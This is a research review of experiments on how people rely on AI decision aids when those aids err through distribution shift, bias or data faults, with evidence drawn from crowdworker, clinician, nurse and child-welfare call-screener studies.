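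Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used ImageNet-16H to study another reason people accept wrong answers, which is that checking takes effort. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when she would be more accurate alone, as long as the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort. If a right answer earns 6 pence more than a wrong one and she would give up half a penny to avoid working it out, she will accept the AI's answer even when it is up to about 8 percentage points less likely to be right than her own.

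An experiment with 180 participants tested bonuses for correct independent answers. A bonus that applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the team's accuracy. A fixed bonus on every image led some people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. The classifier had been trained on the distorted images, so its confidence was a reasonable guide to where human effort would help. If a classifier were confidently wrong on images unlike its training data, the low-confidence scheme would offer no bonus where people most needed a reason to check.

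### Newer vision models

Classifiers are catching up with people at recognizing images degraded by blur or snow. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now train on enormous collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and snow. The corruptions Zhang and colleagues used were out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but they probably aren't for these models.

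Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested how well 58 vision models and 19 students in a laboratory classified the images. The best models matched or beat the best students. The students saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, so people with more time might do better.

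Newer models can also express doubt in words, though not consistently. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) gives an example in which the language model Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence from a clear photograph. As the researchers blurred the photograph, Claude's answers became vaguer or wrong and its stated confidence fell to 60%, but it did not refuse to answer. In another example, GPT-4V declined to describe the sheep in a very noisy photograph because it could not make out the details. A person who received such a refusal would know to look for themselves, while a wrong answer with 60% confidence could still persuade them.

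## Explanations, training and trust rules written in advance

People can often see that a classifier has mislabelled a blurred photograph, but they have less evidence for judging whether an AI has predicted a price correctly or was right to label a comment toxic. Designers have tried to help by explaining the AI's answers, training people before they use it, and asking them to decide in advance which cases to leave to it.

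### How an explanation could reveal or hide a shift

An explanation could expose an error by showing that the AI relies on something that doesn't fit the case. Suppose a model prices apartments partly by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. This works well enough for ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms. If the model prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1.5 million, anyone who sees the formula can work out that the bathrooms add $1,050,000, more than most buyers would pay for them. Someone who sees only the price has to suspect the error without knowing its cause.

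The same could happen with text. The toxicity detector that Lai and colleagues used flagged a comment from someone who swore while thanking another user for making them laugh. If highlighting shows that the swear word triggered the flag, a reader can see that the detector ignored the tone.

But an explanation gives people more to read, and they may study the formula instead of the apartment. It can anchor them, pulling their next estimate towards a number they have just seen or worked out. It can also make a wrong answer look carefully reasoned. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, add that an explanation may stop describing the model faithfully when the data shift, and people may then overrate the AI.

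### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used the bathroom formula in four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers. The paper began as a 2018 preprint and appeared at a conference in 2021. Its model was a linear regression, which predicts a price by adding up weighted features, and the researchers fitted it to apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015:

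price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A longer version also used the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and four other features. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. On the ordinary apartments in the experiments, they gave the same predictions once rounded to the nearest $100,000.

Every participant with a model saw all eight features of each apartment and the model's predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula. Because the predictions were the same either way, any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

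In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then priced 12 more without feedback. About 250 of them had no model. For each of the 12 apartments, the rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, 83% too high. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 for it, but would give $816,000 for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom.

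These apartments are only partly out-of-distribution. The real one was a rare case from the same dataset as the model's training data. The invented one combined ordinary values in a way that probably did not appear in that data. Participants saw only these two cases, but someone using a model after a real distribution shift might see many.

On the ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model itself. On the real two-bathroom apartment, people with a model made smaller errors than the model, but larger errors than people without one. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so seeing the model's price must have caused the extra error.

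Seeing the formula helped people predict the two-feature model's prices, but it didn't help them correct the model. The last column of the next table shows how much closer people's estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were to the model's price when they could see the formula. These differences are in standard deviations of people's estimates, converted from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Extra closeness to the model's price |
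|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | All prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | about 400 | People did not guess the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | about 400 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 |

The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people from elsewhere. The effect was at least as large when prices were closer to those in the rest of the country, so unfamiliar prices don't explain it.

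Showing people the formula had a modest effect in dollar terms. In the first experiment, people who saw it ended up about $37,000 closer to the model's price, while the formula had added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Hiding the formula would therefore have corrected only a small part of the error, most of which came from showing people the price at all.

The results for the real apartment are harder to interpret. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula made significantly larger errors in pricing the apartment, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's price. When an estimate lies between the true price and the model's price, a larger error puts it closer to the model's price. Both results can hold only if many estimates fell outside that range.

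### Overload, anchoring and the warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the formula made correction harder. People working through coefficients may be too overloaded to notice a strange layout. They may also anchor on their own guess of what the model would say, which stayed on the screen while they gave their final estimate. People who saw the formula could predict the model's high price accurately, so that guess was too high. People who couldn't see it tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

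This account fits the third experiment, where the formula made practically no difference. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they learned that a model existed, so they had already looked at each one without a formula to distract them. When they saw the model's prices, the number on the screen was their own first estimate. The experiment had enough participants to make a gap like the one in the second experiment very unlikely, so the result wasn't just due to a small sample.

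The third experiment also had three practice apartments instead of ten and left out the guessing step, and any of these changes could have contributed to its results. The researchers did not randomly assign people to answer first or later within one experiment, so the evidence does not show that people should always answer before they see the AI's prediction.

An earlier pilot also showed a limit to answering first. People estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those who could see the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price. They had apparently learned the formula from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves. An explanation can therefore increase the overlap between a person's errors and the AI's, and when it does, an answer given first is no longer an independent check.

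The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but the formula still kept people closer to the model's price, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asking them to consider this. The message moved people's estimates away from the model's price by about a third of a standard deviation on each of two invented apartments, the three-bathroom one and a second with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

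With the message, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But on the smaller apartment, people who saw the formula were still 0.16 standard deviations closer to the model's price, so some effect may have remained.

The researchers consider this consistent with overload, because the message told people what they might have overlooked. It also fits the idea that the formula had made a high price look justified, since telling people directly to consider the layout could counter that too. The experiment recorded prices and confidence ratings, but not what people noticed. The evidence that the formula added credibility is mixed. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature version. The second experiment found no significant difference.

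The message resembles the outlier warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements*, which also brought people closer to the right adjustment. Both kinds of warning were always correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to spot unusual cases, but such a model would miss some of them and flag some ordinary cases. They also suggest, but did not test, hiding the formula until people ask for it.

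Adding interactive controls did not help people in the recidivism experiments either. These results give little reason to expect that showing people how a simple model works will alert them to a shift.

### Training people to criticise the AI

People might make better use of an AI if they had practised finding its mistakes. In *To Err Is AI!*, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this by asking people to decide whether the writers of hotel reviews had really stayed at the hotel. They recruited 324 people and analysed data from the 234 who passed every attention check. The AI was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that the researchers had trained further on labelled reviews. To explain its predictions, it highlighted the ten words that most influenced each one.

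Participants judged ten reviews, did eight training tasks, then judged ten more. In training, they marked whether the AI was right, corrected its highlights, and then learned what they had missed. The AI was wrong on half of these tasks, and half of the explanations were uninformative. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The training did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and accuracy among those who took it fell from 67% to 63%. They switched to the AI's answer in 28% of initial disagreements, down from 34%. When they had started out wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they had started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

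The training may not have caused the fall in accuracy, however. The change in accuracy between the two batches of reviews did not differ significantly across the four groups, including the control group. Sessions averaged about 51 minutes, so some people may have been tired.

The test did not include shifted cases. The researchers motivate the study with the problem of unfamiliar data, but they drew the reviews from held-out parts of the same dataset, and the AI was right on 80% of each batch. In training it was right only half the time, whereas a harmful shift would make it less accurate in the test than in training.

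A general loss of trust reduces accuracy more when the AI is usually right. The participants were also too sceptical to begin with, estimating that the AI had been right on about 5.8 of every ten reviews when it had been right on eight. Training that emphasises mistakes suited them poorly, but it might be less harmful, or helpful, for people who trust an AI too much on shifted cases.

The order of the training tasks may also matter. Among people who saw the AI's worst examples first, the rate of switching to its answer fell from 39% to 29%. The researchers warn against giving users a bad first impression, though the differences between orders were not statistically significant.

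Another option is to teach people about machine learning in general, which Lu and Yin recommend and Chiang and Yin studied in 2022. *To Err Is AI!* cites the 2022 study as evidence that laypeople need some knowledge of AI to check an explanation at all.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

People can be taught the kinds of cases on which the AI does worse than they do. This is more specific than general scepticism, which doesn't tell them which answers to reject. Mozannar and colleagues developed one version in 2022, based on a simple model of learning in which people apply the lesson from a training example when a new case resembles it and otherwise fall back on their existing habits.

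Each lesson has four steps:

1. The person answers a question.
2. They learn whether they and the AI were right.
3. They see a description of similar cases, with two contrasting examples that mark where the lesson stops applying.
4. They write a rule in their own words about when to use the AI.

An algorithm chooses the examples one at a time, and each time it picks the one that would reduce the team's errors most. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove a limit on how bad the result can be:

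*E* ≤ 0.63 × *E*(best) + 0.37 × *E*(none)

Here *E* is the team's error rate on the labelled cases after the chosen lessons, *E*(best) is the rate after the best possible set of the same size, and *E*(none) is the rate with no lessons. If the error rate would be 30% with no lessons and 20% after the best set, the algorithm's lessons would bring it to at most about 23.7%. The proof assumes that people learn as the model describes, and that the same decision, either to trust the AI or to ignore it, is right for every case within each lesson's reach. It also covers only cases like the labelled ones, so it gives no guarantee after a shift.

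The researchers tested the method on questions about pairs of Wikipedia passages, after removing a sentence to make the task harder. About half of the people who took the lessons worked out where the AI failed, and this half performed better. They may have been better at the task anyway, so their higher scores don't measure the effect of teaching.

The researchers simulated the AI in this experiment and concentrated its errors in particular groups of questions, because a leading real model had only a few small regions of error. The method depends on errors that cluster, since people can't learn to anticipate errors that follow no describable pattern. A distribution shift might make the lessons easier to write, because an AI that fails on a whole new type of case has an obvious region of error. However, the experiment did not score familiar and shifted cases separately.

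### From lessons to automatic descriptions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used real AI models and had software find and describe the regions. Their system, IntegrAI, uses records of what people answered alone and when they used the AI's answer to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when they should have relied on it. A language model then writes a short description of each group and revises it using examples that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. A description might tell people to ignore the AI on a highway at night.

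In one experiment, people decided whether a blurred photograph from a car contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo and read its one-sentence explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo is an OpenAI language model that is several generations old as of 2026. The table gives average accuracy.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
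| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and a recommendation on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points and made the team 3.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. They made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that the AI's large lead over people and its convincing explanations left little for the lessons to improve. Recommendations on each case, which told people whether to rely on the AI, did not significantly help in either task.

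Some of the gain on traffic lights may have come from practice. Another group had a simpler version, with examples and feedback from regions that a different method had chosen, but no descriptions of the regions. They scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two groups is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the experiment can't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

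This experiment also had no separate score for shifted cases. The blur made the photographs harder for people, but everyone judged images from the same collection. If a new case falls outside every region, IntegrAI defaults to whatever the person would have done without it. If a new case resembles one of the regions, the person may apply a lesson that is no longer true. For example, a rule to trust the AI in cities by day might come from clear American streets and fail in fog or in a country with different traffic lights. Someone would need to collect answers and outcomes from the new cases before the system could teach anything about them, so it could not prepare people for an unexpected shift.

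### Keyword rules for a toxicity detector

Lai and colleagues had people write the rules themselves, an approach they call conditional delegation. It suits jobs such as moderating online comments, where there are too many decisions for anyone to check each one. A moderator chooses a keyword before the detector classifies any new comments. The system then reports a comment only if it contains the keyword and the detector classifies it as toxic.

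The researchers compared this with two alternatives. A manual rule reports every comment containing the keyword, as Reddit's AutoModerator tool can do. The detector alone reports every comment it classifies as toxic.

The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and analysed data from 234. Half of the recruits wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which were in-distribution for the toxicity detector, and half for Reddit comments, which were out-of-distribution. Participants could search the comments and had to submit at least ten keywords. They weren't told which comments were actually toxic or how accurate the detector was. Some wrote rules manually. The rest saw the detector's predictions, and some of that group also saw explanations.

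The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. The researchers calculated it both as an average over a person's rules and for all the rules together, which they call union precision. The two can differ widely. Suppose nine of a person's rules each report 10 comments, 9 of them toxic, and the tenth, based on a common word, reports 400 comments, 200 of them toxic. The average precision is 86%, but if no comment matches two rules, the union precision is only 57%, because most of the reported comments come from the tenth rule.

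Reporting very few comments makes high precision easy to achieve, so coverage, the number of comments the rules apply to, also matters. The researchers combined the two in a reward, the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones, and based participants' bonuses on it. For example, a hypothetical detector that reports 1,000 comments with 58% precision earns 580 − 420 = 160. Rules that cut this to 300 reports with 70% precision earn 210 − 90 = 120, because they miss 370 toxic comments that the detector would have caught.

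The next table compares the rules that used the detector with each alternative.

| Comparison | Wikipedia (in-distribution) | Reddit (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, against the detector alone | Higher | Higher |
| Average precision, against manual rules | Higher | No significant difference |
| Union precision, against manual rules | Higher | No higher, and lower for one group |
| Reward, against manual rules | Higher | No higher, and lower for one group |

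On Wikipedia, the combination was more precise than either the detector or the manual rules, so the team achieved complementary performance. On Reddit, it was more precise than the detector but no more precise than the manual rules. If the researchers had compared the combination only with the detector, conditional delegation would have looked successful on shifted cases too.

The detector was a poor starting point on Reddit, where only 58% of the comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic were actually toxic. A few insults were such reliable signs of toxicity on Reddit that a moderator could earn a high reward by reporting every comment that contained one. The detector was more useful for ordinary words. On Wikipedia, for instance, it could often identify whether "you" was part of a personal attack.

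The comparison, like the tumour figures from different hospitals, can't separate the effect of the shift from other differences between the sites. The researchers note that crowdworkers may know Reddit better, and that common insults may happen to work well as rules there.

### How explanations affected the rules

One form of explanation highlighted the words behind each toxic prediction, and the other also listed the 15 words that the detector relied on most often in that set of comments. Neither significantly improved the rules on either site. People with the list wrote rules faster than those who saw only predictions, and many more of their keywords came from the list.

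On Reddit, the group with the list had lower union precision than both the manual group and the group with predictions alone. The list showed words the detector often used, regardless of how well it used them. For most words on the Wikipedia list, the detector was more precise on comments containing the word than on comments in general, so the word would have made a good rule. This was true of only six of the 15 words on the Reddit list. Lai and colleagues conclude that the list primed people to choose common words without checking them.

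The list wasn't the only cause. One common swear word was a precise rule on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where people often use it harmlessly. On Reddit, 58.6% of the group with the list chose it, and so did the same share of the group that saw only predictions. It was not among the ten most popular keywords in the manual group. Seeing the detector's predictions seems to have been enough to make the word look like a good choice.

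People showed little sign of noticing how much worse the detector was on Reddit. Their confidence in it, in their own rules and in the combined system did not differ significantly between the two sites. They rated their understanding of the detector slightly lower on Reddit, but the difference was just short of significance. As in the speed-dating experiments, people had no correct answers to check the AI against.

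People on the Reddit task saw Reddit comments while they wrote their rules, and the researchers scored the rules on the same collection of comments. The experiment therefore shows how well people can adapt an outside model to a new community that they can examine first, which is easier than coping with a shift that happens after the rules are written. For example, a moderator might sensibly have trusted the detector on Wikipedia comments containing the swear word, but using the same rule on Reddit would have led them to report many harmless comments.

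## Clinicians, call screeners and other professionals

The crowdworkers who wrote rules for Reddit comments could check the detector only against the comments. Nurses and social workers have training, experience and often information their AI aid lacks, so professionals might catch more of its mistakes.

Few studies of professionals label cases as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Most substitute a known failure of the aid, such as a software fault, a model the researchers deliberately biased, or predictions they already knew were wrong. These studies show how people respond to bad advice, which a harmful shift also produces. But an out-of-distribution case may also look unusual and put a professional on guard, and studies that use ordinary cases do not capture this effect.

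### A fault in a child-welfare risk score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk tool that draws on administrative records. For each child, it estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the probability that someone will report the child again. It converts both to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

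The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with the scores the same model gave on recalculated inputs. Most were equal or close. The fault partly resembles a distribution shift, because the model received more zeros than the families' records contained, but the families themselves need not have been unusual.

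The researchers used data from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were linked to open investigations, which left 11,802 reports.

The call workers used the tool. They still chose to investigate about 45% of reports, probably because the county investigates as many as it can, but their choices followed the recalculated score more closely than before. Among reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

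They didn't follow it blindly, however, as the next table shows.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed as needing approval to dismiss | 66% |
| Displayed as needing approval to dismiss, by mistake | 57% |

Call workers corrected scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. If a report should have required approval to dismiss, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, they investigated clearly less often only in the top band.

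The investigations mostly supported their choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the fault using regressions and also found that call workers were less likely to follow a miscalculated score. But in reports that needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, they found slight automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it.

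Other professionals may correct errors in the opposite direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges sentenced more leniently when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

### What the fault cannot show

Nobody randomly assigned the reports to correct and incorrect scores, so the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose two families have a displayed score of 13, but one should have had 18 because the fault hid several earlier investigations. That family has the more worrying record, so a call worker who ignored the tool and read the records would be more likely to investigate it, even without suspecting that the score was wrong.

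The data therefore rule out blind obedience, but they don't show that call workers recognised the errors. The recidivism experiments had the same problem, since agreement with the classifier's wrong predictions also fell among people who never saw those predictions. A better test would give call workers the same reports and show some of them the wrong score and others no score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not approximate this test with older data because they could not reproduce the fault for the period before the tool.

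Call workers investigated more of the highest-risk reports after the tool was introduced, and the rate was about the same whether or not the displayed score was far too low. A low score can't have prompted the extra investigations. Perhaps the tool made call workers study the records more closely, or perhaps the families with hidden records would have looked more worrying than the rest even without the tool. The researchers know of no change in policy or in the types of call around that time, but they can't choose between these explanations.

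Call workers may also ignore some scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of child-welfare workers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If the Allegheny call workers did the same, the large gap for displayed scores of 11 to 15 would reflect their own reading of the reports more than any judgement about the tool.

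The recalculated score is also only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, and that prediction could still have been wrong. Social workers opened cases only for families they investigated, so there is no record of how many serious cases the call workers dismissed. Without that number, nobody can calculate the team's accuracy or compare it with the accuracy of the tool or of unaided call workers.

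### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University ran an experiment that included an unaided condition, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results are mainly about people in training. Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

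Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

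Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI, so a loss can exceed 100%. For example, if unaided participants gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points, the best predictions would widen the gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The worst would nearly close the gap or reverse it, making participants worry more about the patients who were not in danger.

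Participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. Working together could therefore have improved accuracy, but participants followed the algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. The screen displayed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away", and people followed the prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it.

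The percentages cover only the two extremes of AI performance, so they don't show whether the aid would help on average. As a rough guide, suppose every prediction were either the most accurate kind, with a gain of 60%, or the most misleading kind, with a loss of 108%. The aid would then help overall only if more than about 64% of its predictions were accurate. A shift could push an aid's accuracy below that level while its developers still quoted a higher figure from the original test data.

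### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) trained models to make a particular kind of error, whereas the AI's errors in the nurse experiment came from an algorithm's ordinary weaknesses. The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) for each patient.

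Participants saw two patients without AI and then six with it, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers chose such biases because a model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that happens to hold in its training data but has no medical basis. A shortcut may go unnoticed until the model is used on patients for whom the pattern fails, so the biased models imitate one way a distribution shift does harm.

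Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The next table gives their accuracy.

| | No explanation | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With the standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| With a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The figures without AI are the same because both groups share one baseline. Without explanations, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it, so the AI would lower accuracy overall if more than about one patient in five were like those in the biased half. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three.

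The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. Their benefit with a biased model was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or a small loss. When a model was using age as a shortcut, its heatmap could reveal this by highlighting low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician had to notice the highlighting, understand what it meant and discount the prediction, much as laypeople with the apartment formula had to notice an odd layout and discount the predicted price.

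Other evidence suggests that specialists gain little from such maps even when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both the predictions and a map of the image areas behind them. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

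### Withholding predictions that are probably wrong

If clinicians can't discount a bad prediction once they have seen it, an aid could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

Each clinician treated nine patients with respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the ones the researchers withheld. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, because no real system would choose perfectly.

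The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers withheld, or would have withheld, the AI's prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Accuracy was still 7 points lower than without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone had to confirm that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have thought first of the conditions for which a prediction was still on the screen.

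This is a best case for a distribution shift, because a real system has to decide what to withhold without knowing the diagnosis. It usually relies on the model's confidence, which a shift can make misleading. Even perfect detection would not have returned clinicians to the accuracy they had without AI.

In both of these clinical experiments, participants always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the difference between aided and unaided work. The comparison between the two groups in the 2025 experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to the groups at random.

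The 2025 results also suggest that wrong predictions can do harm even when people follow them less often than right ones, as the call workers did. Clinicians who saw predictions that were nearly all wrong made the correct decision half the time, so they must have rejected roughly half of the bad advice. If they accepted most of the good advice, they too followed wrong predictions less often than right ones. But the wrong predictions made them 12 points less accurate than they were alone.

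### More and less experienced professionals

In the 2025 experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among doctors, who train for longer. Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before lost 9 points and recovered them all when the predictions were withheld. Clinicians new to such tools lost 12 points and recovered only 3. These analyses were exploratory, without significance tests, and the experienced users were more often doctors, older and male, so their experience with AI may not explain the difference.

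In the 2025 study *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, eye doctors saw simulated AI answers, some correct and some incorrect. Trainees were right 66.5% of the time when the AI was correct and 41.5% when it was wrong. The differences were smaller for experts, averaging 9.7 points, and were not statistically significant.

As with the dermatologists who resisted misleading advice, a small difference may mean that experts used good judgement or that they generally disregarded the AI's answers. If experts ignore an aid, a shift can't hurt them much, but the aid won't help them on familiar cases either.

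### Scans from new hospitals and patient groups

Medical imaging allows a more direct test of distribution shift than a deliberately biased model does, because models are often used on scans from hospitals and scanners that were not in their training data. The *WILDS* tumour detector was less accurate at a new hospital, but this result covers only the model working alone. To measure the team's accuracy, researchers need doctors to read scans from hospitals in the training data and from new ones, both with and without the aid.

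*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested six radiologists with a model called VersaMammo. The radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. VersaMammo alone had a macro-F1 of 52.9%. Macro-F1 averages F1 across the grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI | Gain over the AI alone |
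|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 years of experience | 46.1% | 56.4% | +3.5 points |
| More than 10 years | 51.1% | 55.0% | +2.0 points |

Both groups therefore achieved complementary performance, which is unusual in this literature. There were only six readers across three levels of experience, so one unusual reader could account for much of a difference. The most experienced readers also read faster with AI, taking 24 seconds per case instead of 52.

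*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a study of eight pathologists, half with more than five years of experience. They judged tissue in three tasks, which covered biopsies, samples frozen during surgery, and samples that show how fully a tumour has responded to treatment. Each pathologist read every case with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, for 3,824 readings in all. With the AI, they performed better, worked faster and were more confident.

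Reading the same cases with and without AI is a strong design for measuring the aid's effect, because the difficulty of the cases is the same in both conditions. It measures the effect of a shift only if the researchers also compare familiar and new sources of cases. Here they drew cases at random from their test sets, with equal numbers of each diagnosis, and compared the two conditions. An average gain could combine a large gain on slides from familiar hospitals with a loss on slides from new ones, where greater confidence would be a risk.

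### Why the call workers may have done better

The call workers had better information about the error than the clinicians did. They heard the call and could look up hundreds of data elements about the family, including the correct records that the fault had replaced with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result.

But extra information alone is not enough. The clinicians in the 2025 experiment saw each patient's medical history, medications and examination findings, none of which the model used, and wrong predictions still misled them. The type of error may explain the difference from the Allegheny result. A call worker who sees five earlier reports in a family's file has evidence that points directly to a higher risk. A clinician whose AI has learned a bad rule about elderly patients sees correct data and must judge whether the AI's conclusion follows from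 it. Most distribution shifts cause the second type of error, because the inputs are accurate but the model's learned pattern fails. The Allegheny result is therefore probably a better guide to data faults than to shifts.

The call workers may also have had more time and more reason to check. They were deciding about real children, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people follow automated advice less blindly when they are accountable for the result. Clinicians in the 2025 experiment received a $50 gift card and expected to spend about 20 minutes on nine written cases, or just over two minutes each. Hospital work has its own time pressure, so in practice the difference could be in either direction.

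The tool gave call workers only a score, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original files.

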